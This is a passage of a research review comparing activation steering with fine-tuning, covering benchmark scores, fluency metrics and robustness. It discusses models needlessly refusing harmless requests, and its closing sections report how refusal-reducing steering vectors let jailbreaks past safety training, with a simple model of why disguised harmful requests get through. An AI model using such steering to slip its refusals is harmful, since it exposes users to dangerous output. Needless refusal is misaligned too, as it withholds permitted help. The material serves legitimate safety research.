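| SFT | 68% | 0.78 | 83% | 0.70 |
| Difference-of-means | 46% | 1.96 | 88% | 1.24 |

LoRA and A-PSR kept more than 90% of their improvement on both models. SFT kept less, and the share kept by difference-of-means steering varied widely between the two.

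A method can have high retention even when its side effects grow. When the requests to the larger model were in another language, LoRA's concept gain rose from 0.819 to 0.989, but its relevance loss rose from 0.187 to 0.510. The stronger target effect offset most of the extra damage in the overall score. Most methods likewise strayed further from the request, while expressing the concept about as well as in English. LoRA's advantage over A-PSR on the smaller model also shrank to almost nothing (0.42 against 0.44).

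### AxBench and its single score

SteerScope took its concept list, three judge prompts and overall score from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a larger scale than before. *AxBench* also used 500 concepts and the two Gemma models. For each steering method and concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the test instructions, picked the one with the highest overall score, and reported the result on the other half.

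| Method | Average overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| SFT (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. That conclusion depends partly on their counting LoReFT as fine-tuning. LoReFT learns to edit activations while the model's weights stay frozen, so it is learned steering by the definition used here, and the SteerScope team also grouped it with the steering methods. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method on AxBench beats both LoRA and SFT. Difference-of-means steering is far behind under either classification.

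AxBench also can't show which method does less damage for the same target effect, because its overall score combines the two. Suppose one method expresses the concept only partly, scoring 1 for concept, 2 for relevance to the request and 2 for fluency. Another expresses the concept fully but gives less relevant answers, scoring 2, 1 and 2. Both get an overall score of 1.5, although only the second has a side effect. A low AxBench score for steering can therefore mean weak steering, a damaged model or both.

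Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the steering methods and plotted how well the answers expressed a concept against how relevant they were. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant. ReFT-r1, a learned method they introduced, produced the answers that best expressed the concept at any given level of relevance. They did not plot this curve for LoRA or SFT, which they tested at only one strength.

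The judge is another source of uncertainty in both benchmarks. When five people rated some of the AxBench answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge was about as reliable as a person, but people did not agree very closely on what counts as good steering, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

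Low scores on AxBench may also reflect poor use of a method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought the score of sparse autoencoder features close to LoRA's by choosing and labelling the features with a better procedure trained on labelled examples.

### Steering in several steps

In May 2026 a learned steering method overtook prompting on AxBench. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, called it FLAS, for flow-based activation steering. A steering vector moves the activation once, in a fixed direction. FLAS moves it in several short steps and works out a new direction before each one:

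$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v\!\left(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation after $k$ steps, $N$ is the number of steps (three by default), $T$ sets the total strength, and $v$ is a trained network that takes a written description $c$ of the concept as input. If $v$ always returned the same vector, FLAS would reduce to adding a steering vector at strength $T$. Because the network takes a description as input, it can steer toward concepts that were not in its training data.

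On such concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With a single step it scored 0.837, so much of its lead came from being able to change direction. On the larger model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. This lead is too small to mean much, because the prompting scores came from earlier papers and the new concepts differed from those AxBench used.

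FLAS did less well in SteerScope. Its overall score rose by 0.615 on the smaller model and 0.854 on the larger one, while prompting's rose by 0.844 and 1.028. The amount of training data may explain this. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts and found that it overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. The SteerScope team trained it on 500, so their result says little about a fully trained FLAS. (A-PSR, trained on the same 500 concepts, beat prompting's overall score on both models.)

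In the SteerScope results for the smaller model, FLAS and LoRA also had similar gains in concept expression, 1.061 and 1.078 points, but FLAS lost 0.671 points of relevance while LoRA lost 0.304. On the larger model, FLAS still lost more relevance for each point gained, 0.36 points compared with LoRA's 0.23. FLAS also kept less of its improvement than LoRA in other languages, retaining 43% on the smaller model and 70% on the larger one.

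FLAS keeps the original weights frozen, but a developer has to train and run a large second network to use it. That network has 97.6 million trained parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, thousands of times as many as a steering vector.

### Steering a model to reason logically

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared steering with fine-tuning on a more practical goal than inserting odd concepts into answers. They wanted models to judge whether an argument is logically valid without being swayed by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, models tend to accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid but has a true conclusion.

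They rewrote each argument with letters in place of the nouns ("All X need Y") and recorded the model's activations on both versions. Then they trained a small network for each steered layer to predict the abstract version's activation from the ordinary one. During use, the software mixes the prediction $\hat a$ into the activation $a$ of each token $t$ in the argument:

$$a_t' = (1 - \alpha_t)\,a_t + \alpha_t\,\hat a$$

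The strength $\alpha_t$ rises steadily from zero to a maximum at the end of the argument.

They scored the models by accuracy, reduced by the gap between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{gap})$$

A model that gets 95% right when they agree and 65% when they conflict has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 30 points, so it scores 56.

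The steering networks and the fine-tuned models were trained only on English arguments. The fine-tuned models used PiSSA, the LoRA variant that caused the most forgetting when Li, Lu and Liu trained Llama on code. The table compares the methods on the same split of the data.

| Model | English: steering | English: fine-tuning | Six widely used languages: steering | Six widely used languages: fine-tuning | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu: steering | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu: fine-tuning |
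|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 94.99 | 98.57 | 85.43 | 84.63 | 65.30 | 70.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.25 | 98.78 | 89.65 | 93.39 | 76.62 | 76.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.77 | 88.09 | 77.71 | 78.17 | 56.49 | 53.68 |

The unmodified models scored between 30 and 52 in English, so both methods had a very large target effect. Fine-tuning was slightly better in English on Qwen and Gemma, and steering was clearly better on Mistral. The small differences could easily reverse in a repeat, because the comparison used a single split and one fine-tuning recipe per model.

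Maraia and colleagues measured side effects only for steering, so their results can't show which method had fewer, even though the target effects were closely matched. At the steering strengths they chose, perplexity on web text in ten languages rose by no more than about 5%. On a multilingual version of MMLU, stronger steering sharply lowered accuracy in factual subjects such as geography, biology and history, but had less effect on formal logic and abstract algebra. This makes sense because the method suppresses what words mean, and a model can't name the capital of Kenya if it treats "Kenya" as X.

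They say that fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, but they didn't test the fine-tuned models on the factual questions. Those models had trained for only one to five passes at a low learning rate, so they may have forgotten very little. An operator could switch the steering off for factual questions, but a user who asks for a logical argument about geography needs logical reasoning and factual recall at once.

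### Training on the data that built the vector

Giving every method the same examples makes a comparison fairer. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steer2Edit* for three goals: refusing adversarial requests, answering truthfully and reasoning more briefly. They built difference-of-means vectors from examples with and without the target behaviour, then fine-tuned models on the examples that showed it.

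At a given accuracy, full fine-tuning shortened reasoning about as much as steering did. On safety, it increased refusals of harmful requests, but often of harmless ones too, and benchmark scores dropped sharply, most of all for Mistral. A rank-1 LoRA hardly changed behaviour, so its results provide little evidence about side effects.

Sun and colleagues built a third method, which converts steering vectors into changes to the weights. It makes a rank-1 change to some attention heads and neurons, scaled by how strongly each one's usual output points along the steering vector, and leaves many others unchanged. Unlike a constant steering vector, each change acts mostly on inputs where the component's output already points in the relevant direction.

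At equal capability, the weight edit increased refusals more than steering did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, the best steering strength raised refusals of adversarial requests from 73.9% to 85.4%, and the edit raised them to 98.2%. Average benchmark accuracy was 76.0% with either method, against 76.6% for the original model. In Llama 2 70B, however, the edit cut average accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7% while reaching 97.0% refusal. The experiment shows that a weight edit made from a steering vector can outperform steering with that vector, but not that editing weights is better in itself, because the two methods also acted on different components.

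Giving methods equal data can favour whichever one needs less of it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trained steering, LoRA and ReFT on only ten example answers for each of 11 tasks, such as translating or writing C++ code. They restricted every method to rank 1 and applied each at every token. Their own method, CLAS, keeps a fixed steering direction and learns how far to push from the current activation:

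$$h' = h + (c \cdot [h, 1])\,d$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction and $c$ is the trained part. CLAS matched or beat LoRA and ReFT on the target tasks. However, CLAS learned its direction from up to 200 labelled prompts that the other two methods didn't get. LoRA was also limited to rank 1, which may be too restrictive, as it was for Sun and colleagues.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found a similar advantage for steering. It compared LoRA with SKOP, which steers the queries that attention layers use to look up earlier tokens. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA had a smaller target effect and a larger loss of general performance. Steering did better on both measures, so ranking the two methods in that test doesn't require a trade-off curve. However, the result applies to small sets of paired examples, and developers usually fine-tune on far more.

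### Were LoRA and SFT given a fair chance?

SteerScope tested its LoRA and SFT models at a single strength each, but tested A-PSR and difference-of-means steering at 14. The team chose among the 14 using English prompts from the same evaluation, and acknowledges that this gives the adjustable methods a small extra advantage. A developer can adjust fine-tuning too, by scaling a LoRA up or down or by stopping training early. A half-strength LoRA might have lost less capability per point of target effect than the one in the table.

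LoRA's training settings also differed between the two models. Its learning rate was 0.0009 on the smaller model and 0.005 on the larger one. From the smaller model to the larger, LoRA's target effect fell from 1.078 to 0.819, while A-PSR's rose with the same settings on both. In another SteerScope test with only 24 training examples per concept, LoRA raised the overall score by 0.39 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger one. So LoRA may have done worse than A-PSR on the larger model partly because its training settings were poorly chosen. High learning rates also made LoRA forget more in experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues.

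Another problem is that the team told the model that wrote the training responses to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". SFT and LoRA learn to imitate whole responses, so a fine-tuned model that wanders off topic may be copying its examples correctly. Some learned steering methods, such as LoReFT, train on the same text and have the same problem. A difference-of-means vector is less affected, because a fault common to both responses in a pair tends to cancel out. A-PSR avoids much of the problem because it learns to mimic the effect of the prompting method's written instructions. Those instructions also put the concept ahead of answering the question, but the prompted models mostly stayed on topic.

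The task may exaggerate side effects. The judge saw answers of at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so every sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge leaves less room to discuss pancakes. Alignment training usually changes how a model answers, for instance by making it more honest, which need not make its answers less relevant. The side effects per point of target effect in SteerScope therefore may not carry over to honesty or flattery, for steering or for fine-tuning.

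None of these comparisons includes reinforcement learning, which caused almost no forgetting when the reward was checkable. They mostly test fine-tuning on a small set of answers written by another model, the kind of training most likely to damage capabilities. LoRA still did better than difference-of-means steering, so a fairer test would probably widen the gap.

### What a matched test would need

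Comparing the two methods at the same target effect requires a trade-off curve between target effect and capabilities for each. We can get these curves by trying several steering strengths and, for fine-tuning, by saving the model at several points during training or scaling a finished LoRA. The whole curve matters because which method preserves capabilities better can depend on the size of the target effect, as in this invented example about flattery.

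| Reduction in flattery | Exam points lost to steering | Exam points lost to LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 points | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 points | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Steering was the better choice at the smallest reduction and LoRA at the largest, so testing only one of these sizes would not show which method is better at the other.

The target effect should be one that developers want, with training responses that are good answers in their own right. Each method's settings should be tuned separately, with similar effort and the same concepts and examples. Fine-tuning should include the simple protections against forgetting that developers already use, such as mixing in general text or training on the model's own correct answers.

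Researchers should test for side effects on written mathematics and factual questions as well as multiple-choice exams, and run every test on both kinds of model. After choosing the settings, they should measure everything again on new questions, as Raj did for CAA. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show which differences are larger than chance variation.

SteerScope already has most of the measurements, and its code is public. Adding a series of saved LoRA and SFT models to its curves would answer much of the question for concept insertion. Doing the same for honesty or flattery would take new training data.

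## Fluency and repetition in generated text

A steered model can keep its score on a multiple-choice exam and still write badly, which is one reason SteerScope also rated fluency. Steering usually acts on every token, so the damage can build up over a written answer.

### How a small push adds up

Suppose a steering vector for carrots multiplies the odds of the word "carrot" by ten at every step. If the word normally has a 1% chance of coming next, it now has about a 9% chance. This doesn't change an exam score that compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D, but in a 100-word answer, "carrot" would appear about nine times instead of once.

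Those nine carrots also make a tenth carrot more likely even without steering, so the answer can end in a loop. Steering may also lead to repetition through attention. Attention layers read stored activations from earlier tokens, so steering at one token can affect all the tokens after it.

The best evidence for the first route comes from an art project. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct continue a Joseph Conrad sea story from its own output while they steered the text between calm and storm. Another model marked each passage as clean or degenerate, a label that covered gibberish, drift from the story and lapses into chatbot talk. Without any intervention, the next passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. So if steering degrades part of an answer,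 switching it off probably won't fix the rest.

However, steering was not the main cause of degenerate text in that project. In runs of 529 passages, 50% were degenerate without steering, 65% with ordinary steering and 44% with prompting. But prompting had a much smaller target effect, with a rank correlation of 0.36 with the intended rise and fall of the storm, compared with 0.80 for ordinary steering.

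Generating several steered passages at each step and keeping the best match raised the correlation to 0.96, but 58% of passages were degenerate. Also rejecting degenerate candidates cut the number of degenerate passages by half to two-thirds in runs where the model could see its last 100 passages. However, this weakened the target effect, with the correlation falling to 0.79.

The second route has less support. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and repetition fell as the answers went on. It also replayed 789 finished answers with and without the edits and found that the stored activations had very little effect on later tokens. This result may not apply to CAA, which steers at every token and so stores far more altered activations.

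The number of steered tokens is a poor predictor of the damage. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set a maximum strength for each choice of tokens, based on when the text became corrupted. For Llama, the maximum was 80 for steering either the last prompt token alone or every output token, 5 for the whole prompt, and 3 for all prompt and output tokens. Steering the model while it reads the whole prompt seems to do more damage than steering it while it writes.

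Steering more often can make answers worse. In a test on 512 arithmetic problems, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that steering before every step instead of only the first changed more answers, but mainly increased the number that got worse. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering at constant strength can make a model repeat words, as in "Since Since Since", and that gradually reducing the strength over the answer helps.

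Some tests can't detect this kind of damage. Herbster and colleagues measured the naturalness of only the first 50 tokens of steered text, so that answers of different lengths would be comparable. At high strengths, their constant steering toward compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, but any problems after the fiftieth token did not affect the naturalness score. Their two conditional steering rules did not lengthen the answers.

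### Injecting a concept and removing toxicity

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of fluency under steering and fine-tuning. The comparison covers Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each tested as a base model (the raw text predictor) and as an instruction-tuned assistant.

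The first task was to inject one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, horses or golf, into answers to generic prompts like "Tell a story". The second was to remove toxic language from answers to prompts written to provoke it. In the injection task, each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens.

| Method | How it changed the model |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Told the model that it specialised in the concept, or to avoid toxic language |
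| SFT | Trained a rank-2 LoRA on 400 sentences about the concept, or on harmless continuations of toxic prompts |
| CAA | Added difference-of-means vectors to the attention outputs of every layer |
| Inference-time intervention | Added directions taken from classifiers to the attention outputs |
| Linear AcT | Rescaled and shifted activations to match those on the desired text |

A 32-billion-parameter model judged each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the prompt. To check the judge, the researchers scored about 1,200 of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the same score as the judge 85% of the time for fluency and 84% for the concept, but only 69% for following the prompt. The judge tended to accept answers that merely expanded on the prompt, such as a definition of belief in reply to "Explain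 a belief".

On the base models, steering methods that injected the concept made the text much less fluent, and the answers strayed from the prompt. Under Linear AcT, for instance, SmolLM3 repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." At the settings tested, prompting and SFT expressed the concepts more clearly and in more fluent text.

The models trained with SFT also picked up the ornate style of their training sentences, which the fluency score doesn't penalise. A developer who wanted to change only the topic would therefore change the style too. For example, when asked for a myth, the smallest Qwen model wrote about a lone carrot thriving through a long, dark night.

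The ranking reversed for toxicity, where all three steering methods removed more of it than prompting or SFT did. Concept-injection benchmarks such as AxBench would miss this advantage. Steering may be better suited to removing content than to adding it, because any harmless continuation will do, whereas an added concept has to fit into the sentence around it.

Steering removed more toxicity here, but Macocco and colleagues report fluency only for the injection task, so we don't know how the extra removal affected fluency. They also told the toxicity judge to ignore coherence, so a model that repeated one harmless word would get the best possible score.

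### Why perplexity misses repetition

Many steering studies check fluency by having a second model compute the perplexity of the generated text. If the text has $T$ tokens and the second model gives each token $w_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

The more predictable a text is, the lower its perplexity. Text stuck in a loop is very predictable, so its perplexity is low even though it reads badly. Two invented 14-word sentences show how repetition lowers perplexity. In the first, suppose each word has a 5% chance when it first appears and the nine repeated words have a 90% chance each. In the second, every word has a 5% chance. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words.

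| Sentence | Perplexity | Distinct words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is hot and the tea is hot and the tea is hot. | 3.1 | 5 | 0.36 |
| The tea went cold while my uncle argued with a parrot about the weather. | 20 | 13 | 0.93 |

By perplexity, the broken sentence is more than six times better. The type-token ratio gets the order right.

Macocco and colleagues found the same thing in real output. A passage that only repeated that carrots are carrot had a perplexity of 4.29, while the good question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31. Across 48 averages, one for each model version and method, the correlation with judged fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio.

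The correlation was zero partly because successful steering often produced repetitive loops with low perplexity, while SFT produced ornate but fluent prose with high perplexity. A study that used perplexity to compare steering with fine-tuning could therefore easily favour steering because its output was repetitive. Perplexity is still useful because a huge rise can reveal gibberish.

Pletenev (2026) encountered this problem in *Perturbation, Not Provenance* while testing whether steering could leave a hidden watermark in text. Steering Qwen3-1.7B toward formal language raised perplexity to only 1.15 times its usual level, or 1.13 times when an independent model scored the text, even though one answer in ten had collapsed into a loop. Gentler steering toward formal or complex language lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times the usual level because the text became more generic.

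Low perplexity alone therefore doesn't show that steering is harmless. *VISPA* (2026), which describes a system for steering models toward particular human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and calls this "minimal degradation". The ratio is 1.15, the same as in Pletenev's looping model. *VISPA* also counts repetitions and gibberish, which is better evidence for its claim.

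Some of the other perplexity results instead measure how well steered models predict text written by people. Raj used Wikipedia articles, and Maraia and colleagues used web text. Because the model isn't scored on its own output, it can't improve its score by repeating itself. The test also can't show whether the model would get stuck in a loop when generating text, since it gets the correct earlier words at every step and never has to continue from its own mistakes.

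The type-token ratio also misses some problems. It ignores word order, so shuffling the words of the parrot sentence would leave its ratio at 0.93. Longer texts also have lower ratios because words like "the" recur, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage from better steering methods. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses a more direct safeguard by counting steering as successful only when the text is readable and shows the target behaviour.

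### Why instruction-tuned models barely moved

On the instruction-tuned versions, all three steering methods scored barely higher for concept injection than no intervention, and most of the steered answers were indistinguishable from the unsteered model's. Only toxicity still fell somewhat. Fluency was close to the maximum of 2, but steering changed the answers too little for this score to show whether it has side effects.

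Other studies have steered instruction-tuned models successfully. LoReFT worked well on the Gemma chat models in SteerScope, and *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a network to produce a steering vector for each request, matched prompting on AxBench. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), replacing activations changed the scores of possible next tokens more in instruction-tuned models than in base ones. So the results of Macocco and colleagues must depend at least partly on their steering method.

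One difference is that LoReFT learns by gradient descent from the text that the steered model should produce, while the three methods that Macocco and colleagues tested are built only from activations, without checking whether the output changes. Macocco and colleagues also changed attention outputs or normalisation layers, whereas the original CAA adds its vector to the residual stream.

Steering strength may matter even more. Macocco and colleagues searched for good SFT settings but report one setting for each steering method, with no sweep over strengths. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), the best strengths for controlling grammatical tense and aspect were 10 to 15 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 200 to 225 in Qwen2 7B Instruct. Pletenev measured activation vectors about 22 times as long in Qwen3-1.7B as in Llama 3.2 1B. Three of the four models in the fluency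 study were from the Qwen3 family, so they could appear resistant to steering when the setting was just too weak.

Steering strength can't easily explain everything, because the same methods steered the base versions of those models. Instruction tuning may make a model more confident about how to answer. Steering that multiplies a word's odds by ten raises its probability from 5% to about 34%, but only from 0.1% to 1%. If instruction tuning had made an off-topic word like "carrot" that unlikely, the same steering would have little visible effect.

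In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) varied the steering strength. They applied difference-of-means steering to 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that were summarising conversations, news and scientific papers. In the next table, positive strengths push toward simple language and negative ones toward complex language. A judge scored 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1.

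| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

At a strength of −1, steering had a very large target effect and reduced fluency by only 0.04 points. Doubling the strength made the language slightly more complex and reduced the remaining fluency by more than half. With positive strengths, the summaries were simplest at moderate values and less simple at 2. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found the same rise and fall in target effect across 50 behaviours. Increasing the strength too far can therefore worsen the prose and weaken the intended behaviour.

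Toxicity was much harder to induce. A safety-tuned Llama 8B produced almost no toxic summaries until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then the text was becoming incoherent. Models often repeated toxic words instead of writing a toxic summary. Safety training seems to have blocked this behaviour in particular, since steering the same model for sentiment worked at lower strengths.

Braun and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to steer and lost less quality, whereas Macocco and colleagues found steering less effective in larger models. The two studies used different targets and layers, and mostly different models, so it's hard to say which pattern is more general.

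Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it gave weaker control than steering in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.2 1B's summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 when the prompt asked for a positive summary, and 0.79 when the model was steered at a strength of 2. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality. The study includes no fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether a LoRA would have done better.

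Braun and colleagues also checked 25 news summaries at each setting for statements that contradicted the article. Llama 3.2 1B produced 4 contradictions without steering, and 9 or 10 when steered toward positive or negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5. Llama 3.1 8B produced 1 without steering and 3 or 4 with it. The samples are small, but the errors often matched the intended sentiment, with good news invented in positive summaries and bad news in negative ones. Invented good news can still read well, so neither a fluency judge nor the type-token ratio would detect it.

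## Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial pressure

Unfamiliar prompts can weaken the intended effect of steering or fine-tuning or increase its side effects, and those written by an attacker can also get past the model's safety training. A method that handles one of these problems well may not handle the others. For example, a steering vector can keep its full effect on new prompts and still make the model much easier to attack.

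### Whether the target effect carries over

Steering has a mixed record on new inputs. Some of Raj's vectors lost their effect in free text. However, the best steering method in SteerScope kept more than 90% of its improvement in other languages, as did LoRA. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier findings that a vector with a good average effect can have no effect on some prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect, and that changes to the prompt can weaken its effect.

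A steering method that works on one model may also fail on another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering off Course* on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They mainly studied function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To build one, a researcher shows the model several examples of a task, such as English words paired with their opposites, and records its activations. A task vector is the activation at one layer, while a function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. The researcher then inserts the vector while the model processes a new word without examples.

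The next table shows how often this worked across 11 tasks. Each figure is the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least 50%, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five worked examples.

| Method | Recovered half | Recovered 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

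These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the best score from a wide search over layers and, for function vectors, also over strengths and numbers of heads. Task vectors did better on larger models, working reasonably well on all seven tested. The study doesn't cover CAA, and inserting a task is different from reducing flattery. But most steering papers test only a few models, and these results suggest that success on those models is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

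Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which adjusts output probabilities by comparing the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. It isn't activation steering as defined here. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models, and it raised the TruthfulQA scores of two, lowered those of three and left five unchanged.

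### A fixed strength under changed conditions

An operator can't choose a new steering strength for every prompt, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* fixes one strength for each method and model, then changes the prompts. It gives the model a role to play, relabels the answer options, translates the questions into Chinese, or encodes them. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the target behaviour.

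The team gives summary verdicts on steering toward refusal in four models, using either CAA or a vector taken from a linear classifier. All eight combinations of model and method failed the test of whether steering has its intended effect on ordinary questions. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test, which requires the score under every changed condition to be at least 80% of the score on ordinary questions.

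| CAA toward refusal | Unsteered | Steered | With a role | Relabelled options | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The drop on encoded questions is doubtful evidence that steering is brittle, although the team reads it that way. Scores fell to about 0.5, which is what guessing gives, and a model that can't decode a question will guess whether or not it is steered. The robustness test doesn't subtract the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions.

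The 80% rule also makes it easier for weak steering to pass. A score that falls to 0.5 passes only if it started at 0.625 or lower. Gemma passed because its steered score on ordinary questions was only 0.58. The milder changes are more informative, and on refusal they moved scores by at most 0.11, sometimes upwards. Steering toward hallucination was less stable. In Llama 2 7B Chat, giving the model a role cut CAA's score from 0.78 to 0.67.

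The benchmark tested general capability only on ordinary inputs, so it can't show whether side effects grow on unfamiliar ones. In Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA and the classifier vector both raised the refusal score from 0.65 to 0.77, but average accuracy on four capability tests rose by 1.5 points with CAA and fell by 11.25 with the classifier vector.

### Specificity under attack

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) measures the side effects of steering on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. The paper calls steering specific if it changes only the intended behaviour, and divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robustness specificity means that it keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for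 example under attack.

In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce needless refusals. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The model should still refuse requests that really are harmful. To test whether it did so under attack, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

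Goyal and Daumé compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods were difference-of-means steering, a classifier direction, two kinds of learned vector, and partial orthogonalisation. Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for needless refusals, subtracts part of its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and removes what is left from the activations. For the other four methods, the training examples included refusals of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé also chose each steering strength to maximise compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, so they gave steering a good chance of being safe.

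The table gives their results before and after difference-of-means steering, scored out of 100. A model trained to detect harmful content assigned the safety scores.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
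| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Most of these vectors appeared safe when tested only on plain harmful requests, but under jailbreaks, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. For Llama 3.1 8B, Goyal and Daumé report a drop of 35% to 55% relative to the starting score, which is 19 to 30 points. The smallest drop, 5 points, came from a learned vector on Qwen that hardly reduced needless refusals and lowered the MMLU score by 29 points.

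General ability held up in most other cases, but three vectors lowered MMLU scores by 7 or 8 points on the Llama models. Goyal and Daumé report that these losses were not statistically significant, but with 500 questions a real loss of that size is still possible. Refusal of plain harmful requests also fell by 7 to 10 points in a few cases, all on the Llama models.

Including refusals in the training examples made little difference. Without them, difference-of-means steering lost the same 28 points of safety under jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B. Partial orthogonalisation sometimes did better. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised compliance with harmless requests by 28 points, close to the 32 from difference-of-means steering. It also lost less safety under jailbreaks, 9 points instead of 15. In general, the methods that reduced needless refusals the most also lost the most safety under attack.

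### Why disguised requests get through

A simple model explains why a vector can leave plain refusals alone and still help attackers. Suppose that later layers measure how harmful a request looks by taking the dot product of the activation $h$ with some direction $w$, and that the model refuses when the result is above zero. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes this reading to

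$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The second term is the same for every request. The next table uses invented readings and a vector that lowers each of them by 2.

| Request | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 5, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Harmless but alarming | 1.5, refuses | −0.5, answers |
| Harmful but disguised | 1, refuses | −1, answers |

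The vector fixes the needless refusal and has no visible effect on the plainly harmful request, whose reading was far above zero. But the disguised request's reading was only just above zero, so the vector lets that request through too. Any strength that fixes the needless refusal here would also let the disguised request through.

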